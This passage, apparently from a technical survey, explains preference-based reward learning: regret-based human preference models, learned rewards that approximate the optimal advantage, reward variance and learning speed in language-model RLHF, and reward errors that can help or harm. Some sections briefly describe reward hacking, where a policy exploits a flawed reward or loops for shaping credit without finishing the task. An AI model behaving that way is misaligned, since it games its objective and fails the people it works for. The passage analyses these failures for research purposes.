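Comparisons can also produce a shaped reward if the overseer considers more than the reward within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people do. They describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, so an overseer who only adds up the reward in each clip prefers the car that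 is about to crash. Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the one that escapes.

They propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of optimal ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

In the corridor, walking from four steps away to two and walking from two steps away to four both earn a true reward of 0, so an overseer who adds up the reward rates them equally. An overseer who judges by regret prefers walking forward, because its regret is 0, while the regret for walking back is $0.171 + 0.154 = 0.325$.

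To test this on people, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants, who had first learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. The regret model predicted their answers better than the model that adds up reward, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. The difference is modest, since these losses mean that the regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the reward model and 50% for guessing.

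People's judgments may also depend on what they know about the task and how the question is asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments on this, including some that trained people to follow a particular preference model and others that changed the question. The aim is to bring human answers closer to the preference model that the learning algorithm assumes. The experiments compare the rewards learned under each model.

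In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) then worked out what happens when people judge by regret but a programmer assumes they add up reward. Training with the Bradley-Terry model finds a function whose sums over the segments predict people's answers. If those answers depend on the sum of optimal advantages, that function is the optimal advantage. The programmer calls it a reward, but it approximates the shaped reward from the corridor example.

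Researchers tested whether a learned reward that carries information about later steps speeds up learning in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. For each world, they fitted a reward model to 100,000 error-free judgements of regret, then ran Q-learning on the learned reward, the exact optimal advantage and the true reward. Learning was fastest on the exact advantage, slower on the learned approximation and slowest on the true reward. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.00003).

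The comparison somewhat favours the learned reward, because Knox and colleagues tuned the Q-learning settings on ten of the learned rewards and used the same settings for the true one. A larger advantage is that a program needs the optimal values to compute regret, so its answers contain information about the solution, which the agent trained on the true reward had to find on its own. The experiment shows that comparisons can pass on this information in a form that speeds up learning, but the answers of a program that only adds up true reward don't contain it.

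Knox and colleagues point out that using an advantage as a reward is wasteful, since an agent can just pick the action with the highest advantage. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes and builds on contrastive preference learning, which avoids this waste. The method assumes that people judge by regret and fits a policy directly to their comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

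### When errors make going in circles worthwhile

If the reward is the exact optimal advantage, no single step can earn more than 0, so no loop can either. A learned approximation doesn't guarantee this, because comparisons don't determine the reward's overall level, and the best action in a state may score slightly above or below 0.

Where episodes can end early, such small errors can change the agent's whole behaviour. If some loop has a positive total reward, an agent without discounting can collect unlimited reward by repeating it and never finishing the episode. If every loop has a negative total, the agent does best by ending the episode, even when it should keep going.

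Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 very small grids. In each run, they compared an agent that used the learned advantage as its reward with one that picked the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the total reward around the most rewarding loop and whether the best policy ends the episode together correctly predicted which agent did better.

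One remedy is to let the overseer also compare segments that continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This moved the learned scores of the best actions closer to 0, but not all the way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) conclude in the published version of the paper that, when episodes vary in length, the standard way of fitting a reward to judgements of regret works only with this uncommon addition.

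If all episodes have the same length, a constant error in the reward does no harm, because it adds the same amount to every episode's total reward. Errors that differ between states can still do harm. A walking gait is a loop of similar movements, so if the learned reward overrates a clumsy gait, the agent may settle on it. This would fit an early lead followed by a low final score, although Knox and colleagues' experiments used grids, not robots.

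For language models, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem of the undetermined reward level in another way. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the paper's regret-based objective, so the analysis doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of zero.

### What QPA's overseer could and couldn't convey

Knox and colleagues' result doesn't apply to QPA, because QPA's scripted overseer adds up the true reward within each segment and ignores everything after it. Given the two clips with the brick wall, it would choose the one in which the car is about to crash. The optimal advantage would predict the opposite choice, so fitting a reward to this overseer's answers doesn't recover the optimal advantage.

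*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) rejects this kind of overseer because its answers don't match human judgements. The paper instead simulates an overseer that compares whole trajectories by regret. Each answer then covers many more actions, which makes it harder to tell which of them mattered. The paper suggests that this is why its results are noisy.

Part of Hu and colleagues' evidence that learned rewards carry information about later steps comes from a small navigation task. An agent has to cross a square from (1, 1) to (10, 10), and the true reward at each step is minus its distance from the goal. Hu and colleagues trained a reward model on just eight comparisons of five-step segments, and observed that the learned reward discouraged detours more strictly than the true reward did.

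Information within the segments is enough to explain this. In their formula, the true reward depends only on the agent's position, so a good move improves the reward only from the next step onwards. A five-step segment contains both the move and the better rewards that follow it, so the reward model can learn to credit the move itself. The learned reward may also just exaggerate differences already in the true reward, which would not involve a longer horizon.

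### Moving reward within a segment

With the scripted overseer, the reward model can still move reward from one step to another, because the overseer's answers depend only on each segment's total reward. Suppose the true rewards in a three-step segment are 0, 0 and 3. A model that assigns 1, 1 and 1 gives the same total, so it makes the same prediction as a model that assigns the true rewards in any comparison that includes the whole segment. The learned reward gives the agent 1 immediately after its first action, whereas with the true reward that action gets no credit until the critic has passed the final 3 back through the earlier steps.

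The loss is the same for any split with the same total, including 2, 2 and −1, which penalises the step that earned the reward. But neural networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, and successive states of a simulated robot are usually similar. A model that learns to score one state highly will therefore probably give some credit to the states just before it.

Such credit could help even when the true reward arrives at every step. In the quadruped tasks, a hard push might increase speed at first but make the robot stumble 20 steps later. The total for a 50-step segment includes both effects, so the reward model could learn to give such pushes a low score as soon as they happen.

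This is an inference from the loss function, and Hu and colleagues' learning curves don't test it. If it is right, the "long-term horizon" in QPA is about 50 steps, the length of a segment. With their discount factor of 0.99, the next 50 steps carry about 40% of the weight that the agent gives to all future reward.

QPA's data augmentation can extend this horizon slightly. Each snippet is 35 to 45 steps long but keeps the overseer's answer about the whole segment, so the answer also depends on the 5 to 15 steps left out, some of which may come after the snippet.

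Overlapping segments, however, limit how freely the model can move reward between steps. If two 50-step segments from the same run start one step apart, they share 49 steps, so the difference between their totals depends only on the first step of the earlier segment and the last step of the later one. If the learned totals matched the true totals on every such segment, any error at one step would have to recur 50 steps later. In practice, the overseer reports only which total is larger, so the learned totals needn't match exactly and the model has more freedom to move reward.

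Moving reward to earlier steps also increases its weight in the agent's objective. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 50 steps sooner counts about 1.65 times as much. This could offset some of the discount on delayed rewards and bring the objective closer to the final score, which is not discounted. It could also lead the agent to overvalue behaviour that is rewarded early.

The larger risk is that the agent collects the early credit without finishing the job. In the three-step example, changing the rewards from 0, 0 and 3 to 1, 1 and 1 adds 1, 1 and −2. Without discounting, this is a potential-based bonus with potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 0. For the guarantee to hold, the model would also have to subtract 1 whenever the agent went back a step. If it doesn't, the agent can keep going back and repeating the first step for credit, like the bicycle that went in circles. Further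 comparisons can correct this, but only if they include this behaviour.

REED's second task, predicting the next state, may also give the learned reward information about later steps, because it might help the reward model recognise actions with good consequences. That information may have contributed to the faster learning on the frozen REED reward.

Some newer methods are designed to assign credit to individual steps. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines many comparisons with a few expert demonstrations, and uses similarity to the demonstrated steps to help identify which parts of a segment mattered. The demonstrations add information that the comparisons don't contain.

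*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) works with ordinary rewards instead of preferences. Discounting weakens the learning signal for actions long before a reward, even important ones, so the method moves reward to the events that best explain the outcome while keeping the total the same. A preference-trained reward model might do something similar by accident, but without a rule for finding those events.

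In language models, *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses potential-based shaping directly. A teacher model that has learned from preferences estimates the value $V$ of a partly written reply. For each new token, the student model receives a reward of $V(s') - V(s)$, where $s$ and $s'$ are the text before and after the token. Over a whole reply, these rewards add up to the teacher's value for the finished text minus its value for the prompt. The student gets feedback on every token, even though the original preferences were about complete replies.

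## How widely a reward separates the behaviours a policy already produces

Besides carrying information about later steps, a reward could be easier to learn from if it gives more widely spaced scores to the things an agent already does. An agent improves by doing more of whichever of those things score well. If a robot only ever shuffles or stumbles, and shuffling earns only slightly more reward, it will be slow to give up stumbling.

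In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for language models. They also found that, as on the quadruped tasks, a language model trained on a learned reward can for a while gain more true reward than one trained on the true reward.

### Accuracy and reward variance

The agent here is a language model, the state is a prompt $x$, and a whole reply $y$ counts as one action. Each episode lasts a single step. Training raises the expected learned reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

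$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of replies to the same prompt that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Razin and colleagues add a second measure, reward variance:

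$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared gap between the scores of two replies drawn from the current policy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes the result in terms of this gap. Replies that the policy never produces don't count, so the same reward can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Reward variance is different from the noise in gradient estimates, which researchers also call variance.

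Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and reward variance only on the size of the gaps, so neither determines the other. For example, suppose a policy gives reply A with probability 0.9 and reply B with probability 0.1. A third reply, C, is so rare that it never turns up in training. The true reward ranks B first, then A, then C. Here are two learned rewards that both rank all three correctly:

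| | C | A | B | Accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reward | −1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.000036 |
| Wide reward | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 |

With two possible replies, the variance is $0.9 \times 0.1$ times the squared gap between their rewards, so the variances differ by a factor of 2,500. Stretching both rewards to the same range would barely change this, because both already span about 1.5 points. Nearly all of the narrow reward's range is the gap between C and the other two replies, which makes no difference to a policy that never produces C. Swapping the wide reward's scores for A and B would leave its variance at 0.09 but lower its accuracy to two thirds.

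### Why low variance slows learning

The main theorem gives a minimum for the time $t_\gamma$ that training needs to raise the expected reward on a prompt by an amount $\gamma$:

$$t_\gamma \ge k \cdot \big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

The average is over the training prompts. The factor $k$ depends on $\gamma$, $\lambda$, the maximum reply length, and how strongly the model's parameters affect its outputs. The agent trains on the learned reward, but the bound holds for gains in any reward, including the true one.

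In the example, the cube root of 2,500 is about 13.6, so the minimum training time is about 14 times as long for the narrow reward. Training on either reward may take much longer than its minimum, so this ratio doesn't predict the actual slowdown. For a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every reply, Razin and colleagues prove a stronger bound with the power −1/2, which raises the factor to 50. In an example this small, the actual slowdown is also roughly 50 if there is no KL penalty, because each update is then proportional to the gap between A and B, which is 0.02 for the narrow reward and 1 for the other.

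The proof builds on a result from *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). A language model computes a number for each possible next token and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. For such a policy, a reply affects the gradient only to the extent that its reward differs from the average.

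One can therefore split the replies at some distance $d$ from the average reward. Let $L$ be the maximum length of a reply in tokens and $J$ the largest effect of the parameters on the model's outputs. Replies within $d$ of the average contribute at most $2LJd$ to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining replies have a total probability of at most $\mathrm{Var}/d^2$, so they contribute at most $4LJ\,\mathrm{Var}/d^2$. Choosing $d = \mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$ gives

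$$\|\nabla\| \le 6LJ\,\mathrm{Var}^{1/3},$$

which is where the cube root comes from.

When the reward variance starts low, the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly. The 2025 proof shows that the variance can't rise faster than $24L^2J^2\,\mathrm{Var}^{4/3}$, so it stays low for a time of order $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$. During that time the parameters barely move, so the policy's expected score barely changes under any reward.

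This analysis assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. In practice, a program estimates the gradient from a few sampled replies, and if the true gradient is close to zero, most of the estimate may be noise. Multiplying every reward by ten increases the reward variance a hundredfold, but it also multiplies the noise by ten. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that such scaling didn't change the trends they saw.

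Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve the problem either. Razin and colleagues (2023) explain that it rescales the gradient for a whole batch of prompts, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute little compared with the others. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, the starting model's replies to many prompts all earned about the same low reward, and reinforcement learning did little to improve them.

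A short phase of supervised training on good replies before reinforcement learning helped. On some datasets, using 1% of the inputs for this phase was enough to reach 96% of the final reward achieved with a full supervised phase. This changes the policy rather than the reward, so that the policy begins to produce replies of differing quality.

### Perfect accuracy with arbitrarily slow learning

Razin and colleagues show that, for tabular policies, a perfectly accurate reward can still make learning arbitrarily slow. Suppose the reward gives every reply a score between 0 and $1/T$, in the correct order, where $T$ can be as large as one likes. The accuracy is 1, but the variance is at most $1/T^2$, so the time to reach a given gain is at least proportional to $T$. Rescaling the reward would fix this case, but not a variant in which a reply that the policy almost never gives scores far above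 the rest, because that reply would set the scale, much as C does in the example above.

A different reward could score one good reply at 1 and all the others close to 0, with those others in the wrong order. It would rank almost every pair incorrectly, yet the policy would quickly learn to give the good reply, in a time at most proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the initial probability of that reply. The errors do no harm because they only misorder replies that the policy soon stops producing, and some errors can even help.

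At almost any level of accuracy, some rewards lead to fast learning and others to slow learning, so accuracy is not itself a drawback. It matters more in other uses of a reward model, such as best-of-N sampling, where a program draws several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters there, so a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal.

The best reward also depends on the starting policy. Suppose a prompt has two good replies. One reward gives 1 to the first reply and −1 to everything else, while another gives 1 to the second reply and −1 to everything else. If a policy already gives the first reply fairly often, it learns quickly from the first reward. Under the second reward, nearly everything it produces scores −1, so there is almost no variance and learning can be arbitrarily slow. The reverse is true for a policy that favours the second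 reply, even if both policies start with the same expected true reward.

### The experiment with a language model

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They treated ArmoRM, a large public reward model, as the true reward, used it to label pairs of replies, and fitted five reward models to the labels. The five differed in the share of prompts for which Pythia itself wrote the replies. For the other prompts, the replies came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of replies by other models.

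They also made a sixth reward by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This made it flat but left it perfectly accurate, because the ranking of replies to each prompt didn't change.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of prompts with Pythia's replies | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
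| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate but flat | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |

Razin and colleagues sampled ten replies to each of 500 prompts, then normalized each reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 across all 5,000 replies, so that the rewards were on a common scale. The variances in the table are therefore roughly the share of each reward's total variation between replies to the same prompt. For the true reward, this share is only about a quarter. The rest is variation between prompts, which doesn't help the policy learn which reply to choose.

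The overseer only compares replies to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't train a reward model to score one prompt higher than another. This may explain why all five learned rewards had a higher variance than the true reward they were trained to imitate.

The policy was trained with RLOO, a policy gradient method that samples several replies to each prompt and compares each reply's score with the average score of the others. Here there were two replies per prompt, so the size of an update depended directly on the gap between their scores. There were three runs for each reward, and each run lasted six epochs, or three passes over the prompts.

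In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, but the lead didn't last. With a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then decline, a case of overoptimisation. The reward models were frozen throughout, so feedback stopping partway through can't explain the levelling off here. The learned rewards had a larger advantage when Razin and colleagues used a smaller model, Pythia-1B, and first gave it supervised training on UltraFeedback.

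The policy improved much more slowly with the flat reward than with the less accurate learned rewards. The flat reward was close to constant on half of the prompts, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from on those. Razin and colleagues report similar trends when they changed that share of prompts or the factor of 0.001.

### How much of the difference variance explains

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy on Pythia's own replies correlated at −0.28 with the gain in the true reward. An average of variance and accuracy predicted that gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

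These correlations are based on only six rewards, the five learned ones and the flat one. The rank correlation between variance and the true gain was 0.71, but with six points it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The negative correlation for accuracy also depends heavily on the flat reward, which was designed to be accurate and slow. Among the five learned rewards, variance and accuracy on Pythia's replies rise together, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. The true reward and the flat reward provide better evidence. Both have perfect accuracy but low variance, and both led to slower early gains than some learned rewards.

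In one set of runs, Razin and colleagues divided each reward by the square root of its average variance within prompts, so that all the rewards started with the same average variance, the quantity in the theorem. Learning still tended to be faster with rewards that had higher variance before this rescaling. Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that the relationship is robust, but it also suggests that something besides the average variance affects the speed. One candidate is how evenly the variance is spread over the prompts, since a policy learns little from a reward that separates replies sharply on a few prompts and hardly at all on the rest.

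A further experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model that led to the highest true reward differed between policies, as the theory predicts. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, those gains didn't lead to a higher true reward.

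### From language models to simulated robots

Razin and colleagues note that their analysis extends to any task in which a softmax policy chooses among a fixed set of actions, so it fits Atari games better than robot tasks. In the racing game Enduro, the true reward has almost no variance for an untrained agent, but human comparisons separated behaviours that the agent already produced. This difference could help explain why the agent trained on human answers beat its baseline, although nobody measured reward variance in that experiment.

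In robot control, the policy usually draws each action from a Gaussian distribution. *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) shows that the gradient for such a policy comes from the slope and curvature of the Q-function averaged over the policy's random variation. The gradient therefore needn't be small when the Q-values of the policy's actions have low variance. Suppose the Q-value rises by 2 for each extra unit of force at a joint. If the policy's forces have a standard deviation of 1, the Q-values have a variance of 4. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, the variance falls to 0.04, but the gradient with respect to the mean force is 2 in both cases.

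A similar limit does hold if the policy's spread, $\sigma$, stays fixed. For a single action, the gradient with respect to the mean is at most the standard deviation of the Q-values divided by $\sigma$. So if one reward gives a policy a much smaller standard deviation of Q-values than another does, it may still be slower to learn from.

These are Q-values, not immediate rewards, though the two are the same when an episode lasts only one step. In the corridor example, the true reward has no variance away from the goal and the shaped reward does, but their exact advantages are the same. So two rewards can have very different immediate variances even when their exact policy gradients are identical.

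In practice, the agent has to estimate the Q-values. Schulman and colleagues point out that a critic makes gradient estimates less noisy but introduces bias. SAC updates its actor using the critic's estimates, so it matters how well those estimates separate actions early in training. A learned reward that immediately separates good actions from bad ones might help the critic do this sooner. That would fit the early lead on the quadruped tasks, but it is a guess.

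Control algorithms also include methods that could offset a flat reward. In theory, policy gradient methods can avoid the problem with a bonus for randomness or with a natural gradient, which measures the size of each step by how much the policy's behaviour changes rather than how much its parameters change. Razin and colleagues consider both impractical for large language models at present. SAC includes a bonus for randomness, and TRPO, the algorithm behind the 2017 MuJoCo results, uses an approximate natural gradient.

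No published experiment in continuous control appears to measure how widely the learned and true rewards separate the same policy's actions and test whether this predicts which agent learns faster. A wider separation could partly explain why agents learn faster on the frozen REED reward, but the learning curves alone can't distinguish this from a difference in reward scale or from information about later steps.

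## Reward errors that keep a policy from settling on mediocre behaviour

Reward variance affects how fast a policy starts to change, but not where it ends up. A reward can push a policy strongly towards behaviour only somewhat better than its current behaviour, and the policy may then settle there. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this can happen to a policy trained on the true reward, and that a proxy reward with the right error can avoid the delay.

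A reward error is any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward. Reward errors fall into three types, based on how they affect the speed at which the true reward rises. Harmful errors slow the rise or reverse it, and benign errors make almost no difference. Beneficial errors make the true reward rise faster than it would if the policy trained on the true reward itself.

### How probability moves between outputs

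The theory covers a language model that answers a single prompt with one of a fixed set of outputs. Each output has a logit, the number that the softmax turns into its probability. In the simplest version, training can change each logit independently, and it follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in infinitely small steps. The logit of output $y$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,A(y),$$

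where the advantage $A(y)$ is the reward for $y$ minus the policy's current average reward. Because the advantage is multiplied by the probability, a common output with a decent reward can gain faster than a rare one with an excellent reward. And since the softmax depends only on differences between logits, an output can lose probability while its own logit rises, if another logit rises faster.

For example, suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.01. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2. Another 79 bad outputs have a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.01 each. The average reward is

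$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 - 0.79 \times 1 = -0.62,$$

so the advantages are 1.62 for the best output and 1.42 for the mediocre one. Multiplied by the probabilities, these give growth rates of 0.0162 and 0.284. The mediocre logit grows about 17 times as fast as the best one.

Suppose a proxy reward wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1 and matches the true reward on every other output. The average falls to −0.98, and only the best output scores above it. The table shows one update of size 1 under each reward.

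| Output | Starting probability | Logit change, true reward | Probability after | Logit change, altered reward | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | +0.0162 | 0.96% | +0.0198 | 1.02% |
| Mediocre | 20% | +0.284 | 25.0% | −0.0040 | 19.9% |
| Each bad output | 1% | −0.0038 | 0.94% | −0.0002 | 1.00% |

Under the true reward, the best output becomes rarer, although its logit went up. Under the altered reward, its probability rises from the start.

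The policy trained on the true reward still does better at first. Its average true reward rises from −0.62 to −0.53 in this one update, while the other policy's falls very slightly. If training continues in small steps, the mediocre output reaches a probability of 90% after about 11 units of time with the true reward, while the best output takes about 50 units to reach 50% with the altered reward. The altered reward leads to better results only later, when the policy trained on the true reward is stuck near 0.8.

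In the example, the true reward has a starting variance of 0.54 and the altered reward only 0.04, so low initial variance doesn't explain this stall. Shang and colleagues point out that the variance under the true reward collapses later, once the policy produces almost nothing but the mediocre output.

The error also has to be large. To keep the mediocre output from gaining any probability, a proxy has to score it below the policy's average, which is about −0.975 in this example. Scoring it at 0.5 instead of 0.8 would leave it well above average. A proxy could score it at −0.98 and still rank every output correctly, so a beneficial error doesn't have to change the ranking. However, an error-free overseer is unlikely to produce such a proxy, because comparisons between mediocre and bad outputs push their scores apart.

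### A delay that can be arbitrarily long

Shang and colleagues' main theorem compares how long the two rewards take to bring the average true reward close to that of the best output, and in any case above that of the mediocre one. If $p$ is the best output's starting probability, then

$$t_{\text{true}} \ge c_1\,p^{-14/13} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_{\text{altered}} \le c_2\,p^{-1},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the rewards and on how close the policy has to get. As $p$ shrinks, the difference between the two times grows without limit.

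In the proof, under the true reward, the mediocre output's logit grows much faster than the best output's. The best output therefore keeps losing probability until the mediocre output has almost all of it. By then the reward variance is almost zero, which makes the gradient tiny, so the policy takes a long time to move away from the mediocre output. Under the altered reward, the mediocre and bad outputs have below-average reward throughout training, so probability moves directly to the best output.

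In the worked example, the bad outputs prolong the stall even after they become rare. They keep the average reward slightly below the mediocre output's 0.8, so the mediocre output keeps gaining probability. Once it has nearly all the probability, the best output recovers only if it is more than about 4.5 times as likely as all the bad outputs together. At the start, the bad outputs together are 79 times as likely as the best output.

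"Arbitrarily long" refers to the difference between the two times, both of which grow as the best output gets rarer. The guaranteed ratio between them grows only as $p^{-1/13}$, so it less than triples when the best output becomes a million times rarer. The actual ratio may be much larger, since these are only bounds.

The theorem also requires an extreme starting policy. If the best output has a reward of 1, the mediocre output 0.8 and the bad outputs −1, the bad outputs must have a combined probability between 4% and 8%, and the best output must have a probability below about one in a million. The policy must therefore start out producing the mediocre output more than 90% of the time. The worked example is far outside these conditions.

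Shang and colleagues' simulations have only five possible outputs, but they show the same pattern. The mediocre output starts with a probability of 50%, the best with 5%, 10% or 15%, and three bad outputs share the rest. With the true reward, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre output and stagnates. The stagnation lasts longer when the best output starts with a lower probability. When the mediocre output is scored at −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. The results were similar when they estimated gradients from sampled outputs.

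Researchers knew of the attraction before this theorem. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, in which the worst starts with a probability of 94%. Learning is quick if the best action starts at 5% and the second best at 1%, but if these two probabilities are swapped, training at first makes the best action less likely. The paper also proves that a policy that starts with equal probabilities for $K$ actions is at most $5K^2/t$ short of the best reward after $t$ updates.

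*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves a $C/t$ bound on the expected shortfall for sampled gradients, but notes that $C$ can be very large after a bad start and that the policy can still get stuck on plateaus. The stall is therefore long but temporary, at least when each logit can change independently.

Whether a policy gets stuck depends on the learning rule as well as the reward. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) tested a policy that initially gave almost all its probability to one of three actions. The policy learned nothing with the exact gradient, but learned to behave well with a different gradient estimator. A natural gradient would also avoid the problem in the worked example, because it removes the factor $\pi(y)$ from the update. The best output's logit would then grow at a rate of 1.62, and the other at 1.42. The theorem therefore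 has little bearing on Christiano and colleagues' MuJoCo agents, whose algorithm approximates the natural gradient.

### Errors that make no difference and errors that do harm

The update rule also explains why many errors are harmless. An output scored below the policy's starting average generally doesn't gain probability, so how far below hardly matters. In the example, the average is −0.62, so a proxy could score one bad output at −0.8 instead of −1 without much effect. An error does matter if it puts the best output below average.

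An error on an output that the policy almost never produces is also benign. If training uses sampled outputs, the error has little effect because the output is rarely sampled. Shang and colleagues prove that the same holds for exact gradients, where every output contributes to each update, because the softmax makes each contribution proportional to the output's probability. But the guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, and a longer run can make the output common enough for the error to matter.

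The best-known harmful error gives a bad output a higher score than the best one. Maximising the proxy reward then teaches the policy to produce the bad output, and this failure is called reward hacking.

An error can also do harm without changing which output scores highest. If a bad output is more likely than the best one and the proxy gives it a middling score, the policy can stall on it, just as it stalls on the mediocre output in the example. The same theorem covers this case, with the two rewards swapped. Someone who checked only the proxy's highest-scoring output would find nothing wrong.

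### When mediocre behaviour is a stepping stone

In a real network, changing one output's logit changes others too. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each output a feature vector $\phi(y)$. The update becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle,$$

where the inner product $\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$ measures how similar two outputs are. It is positive if training on $z$ raises the logit of $y$ and negative if training on $z$ lowers it.

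If the best and mediocre outputs have a negative inner product, every increase in the mediocre output's probability lowers the best output's probability and lengthens the stall. Some starting policies never escape, even though their parameters could be set to give the best output nearly all the probability.

A positive inner product can reverse the conclusion, because learning to produce the mediocre output then also makes the policy more likely to produce the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that, for a certain range of feature vectors, the true reward then causes no such stall. If the two outputs' features are similar enough, giving the mediocre output a low score is harmful, because making it less likely also makes the best output less likely, and the policy never gets close to the best reward. Whether an error helps can therefore depend on how the network generalises, which is hard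 to know in advance.

### Harm-aware accuracy

These categories suggest a different way to judge reward models. Where ordinary accuracy requires the preferred reply $y^+$ to outscore the rejected reply $y^-$, Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy requires only that

$$\hat r(y^-) < \max\{\hat r(y^+),\,\bar V\},$$

where $\bar V$ is the average learned reward of the policy's own replies to that prompt. It thus forgives a wrong ranking if the rejected reply scores below this average, since that reply shouldn't attract probability.

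The test of this measure used four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, each trained three times with each of 13 public reward models. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. A variant that also gave less weight to improbable replies didn't help consistently.

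Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the reward model that had the highest ordinary accuracy raised the true reward by 0.278. The reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy raised it by 0.374, the most of all 13. However, their harm-aware accuracies were 0.926 and 0.930, a difference of only two prompts out of 500. The reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy was also the best one for the smaller Llama model. For the OLMo model, it was slightly worse than the one with the highest ordinary accuracy, and for the Qwen model, the same reward model scored highest on both measures.

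For the Qwen model, the two measures differed for only three of the 13 reward models. The Qwen model had no instruction training, so its own replies probably scored so low that few rejected replies fell below their average.

Neither measure predicted the worst failure. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward, which had an ordinary accuracy of 0.828, produced the largest gain of all for the OLMo model but lowered the true reward by 1.9 for the smaller Llama model and by almost 1 for the Qwen model. This supports the claim that a reward's usefulness depends on the policy, but it also shows that the new measure misses a lot.

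No policy in the experiment was trained on ArmoRM, the true reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether training on a learned reward can work better than training on the true one. It also can't show whether beneficial errors caused the early lead that Razin and colleagues found with Pythia.

### Partial credit for half-correct replies

A second experiment tests the stall more directly. Shang and colleagues took 4,000 prompts and added to each two instructions from IFBench, a set of instructions that can be checked automatically, such as starting the response with a verb. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several replies to the same prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction a reply followed. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

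If the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. If it initially followed both about equally often, either reward tended to work well. The results were similar for a Llama and an OLMo model.

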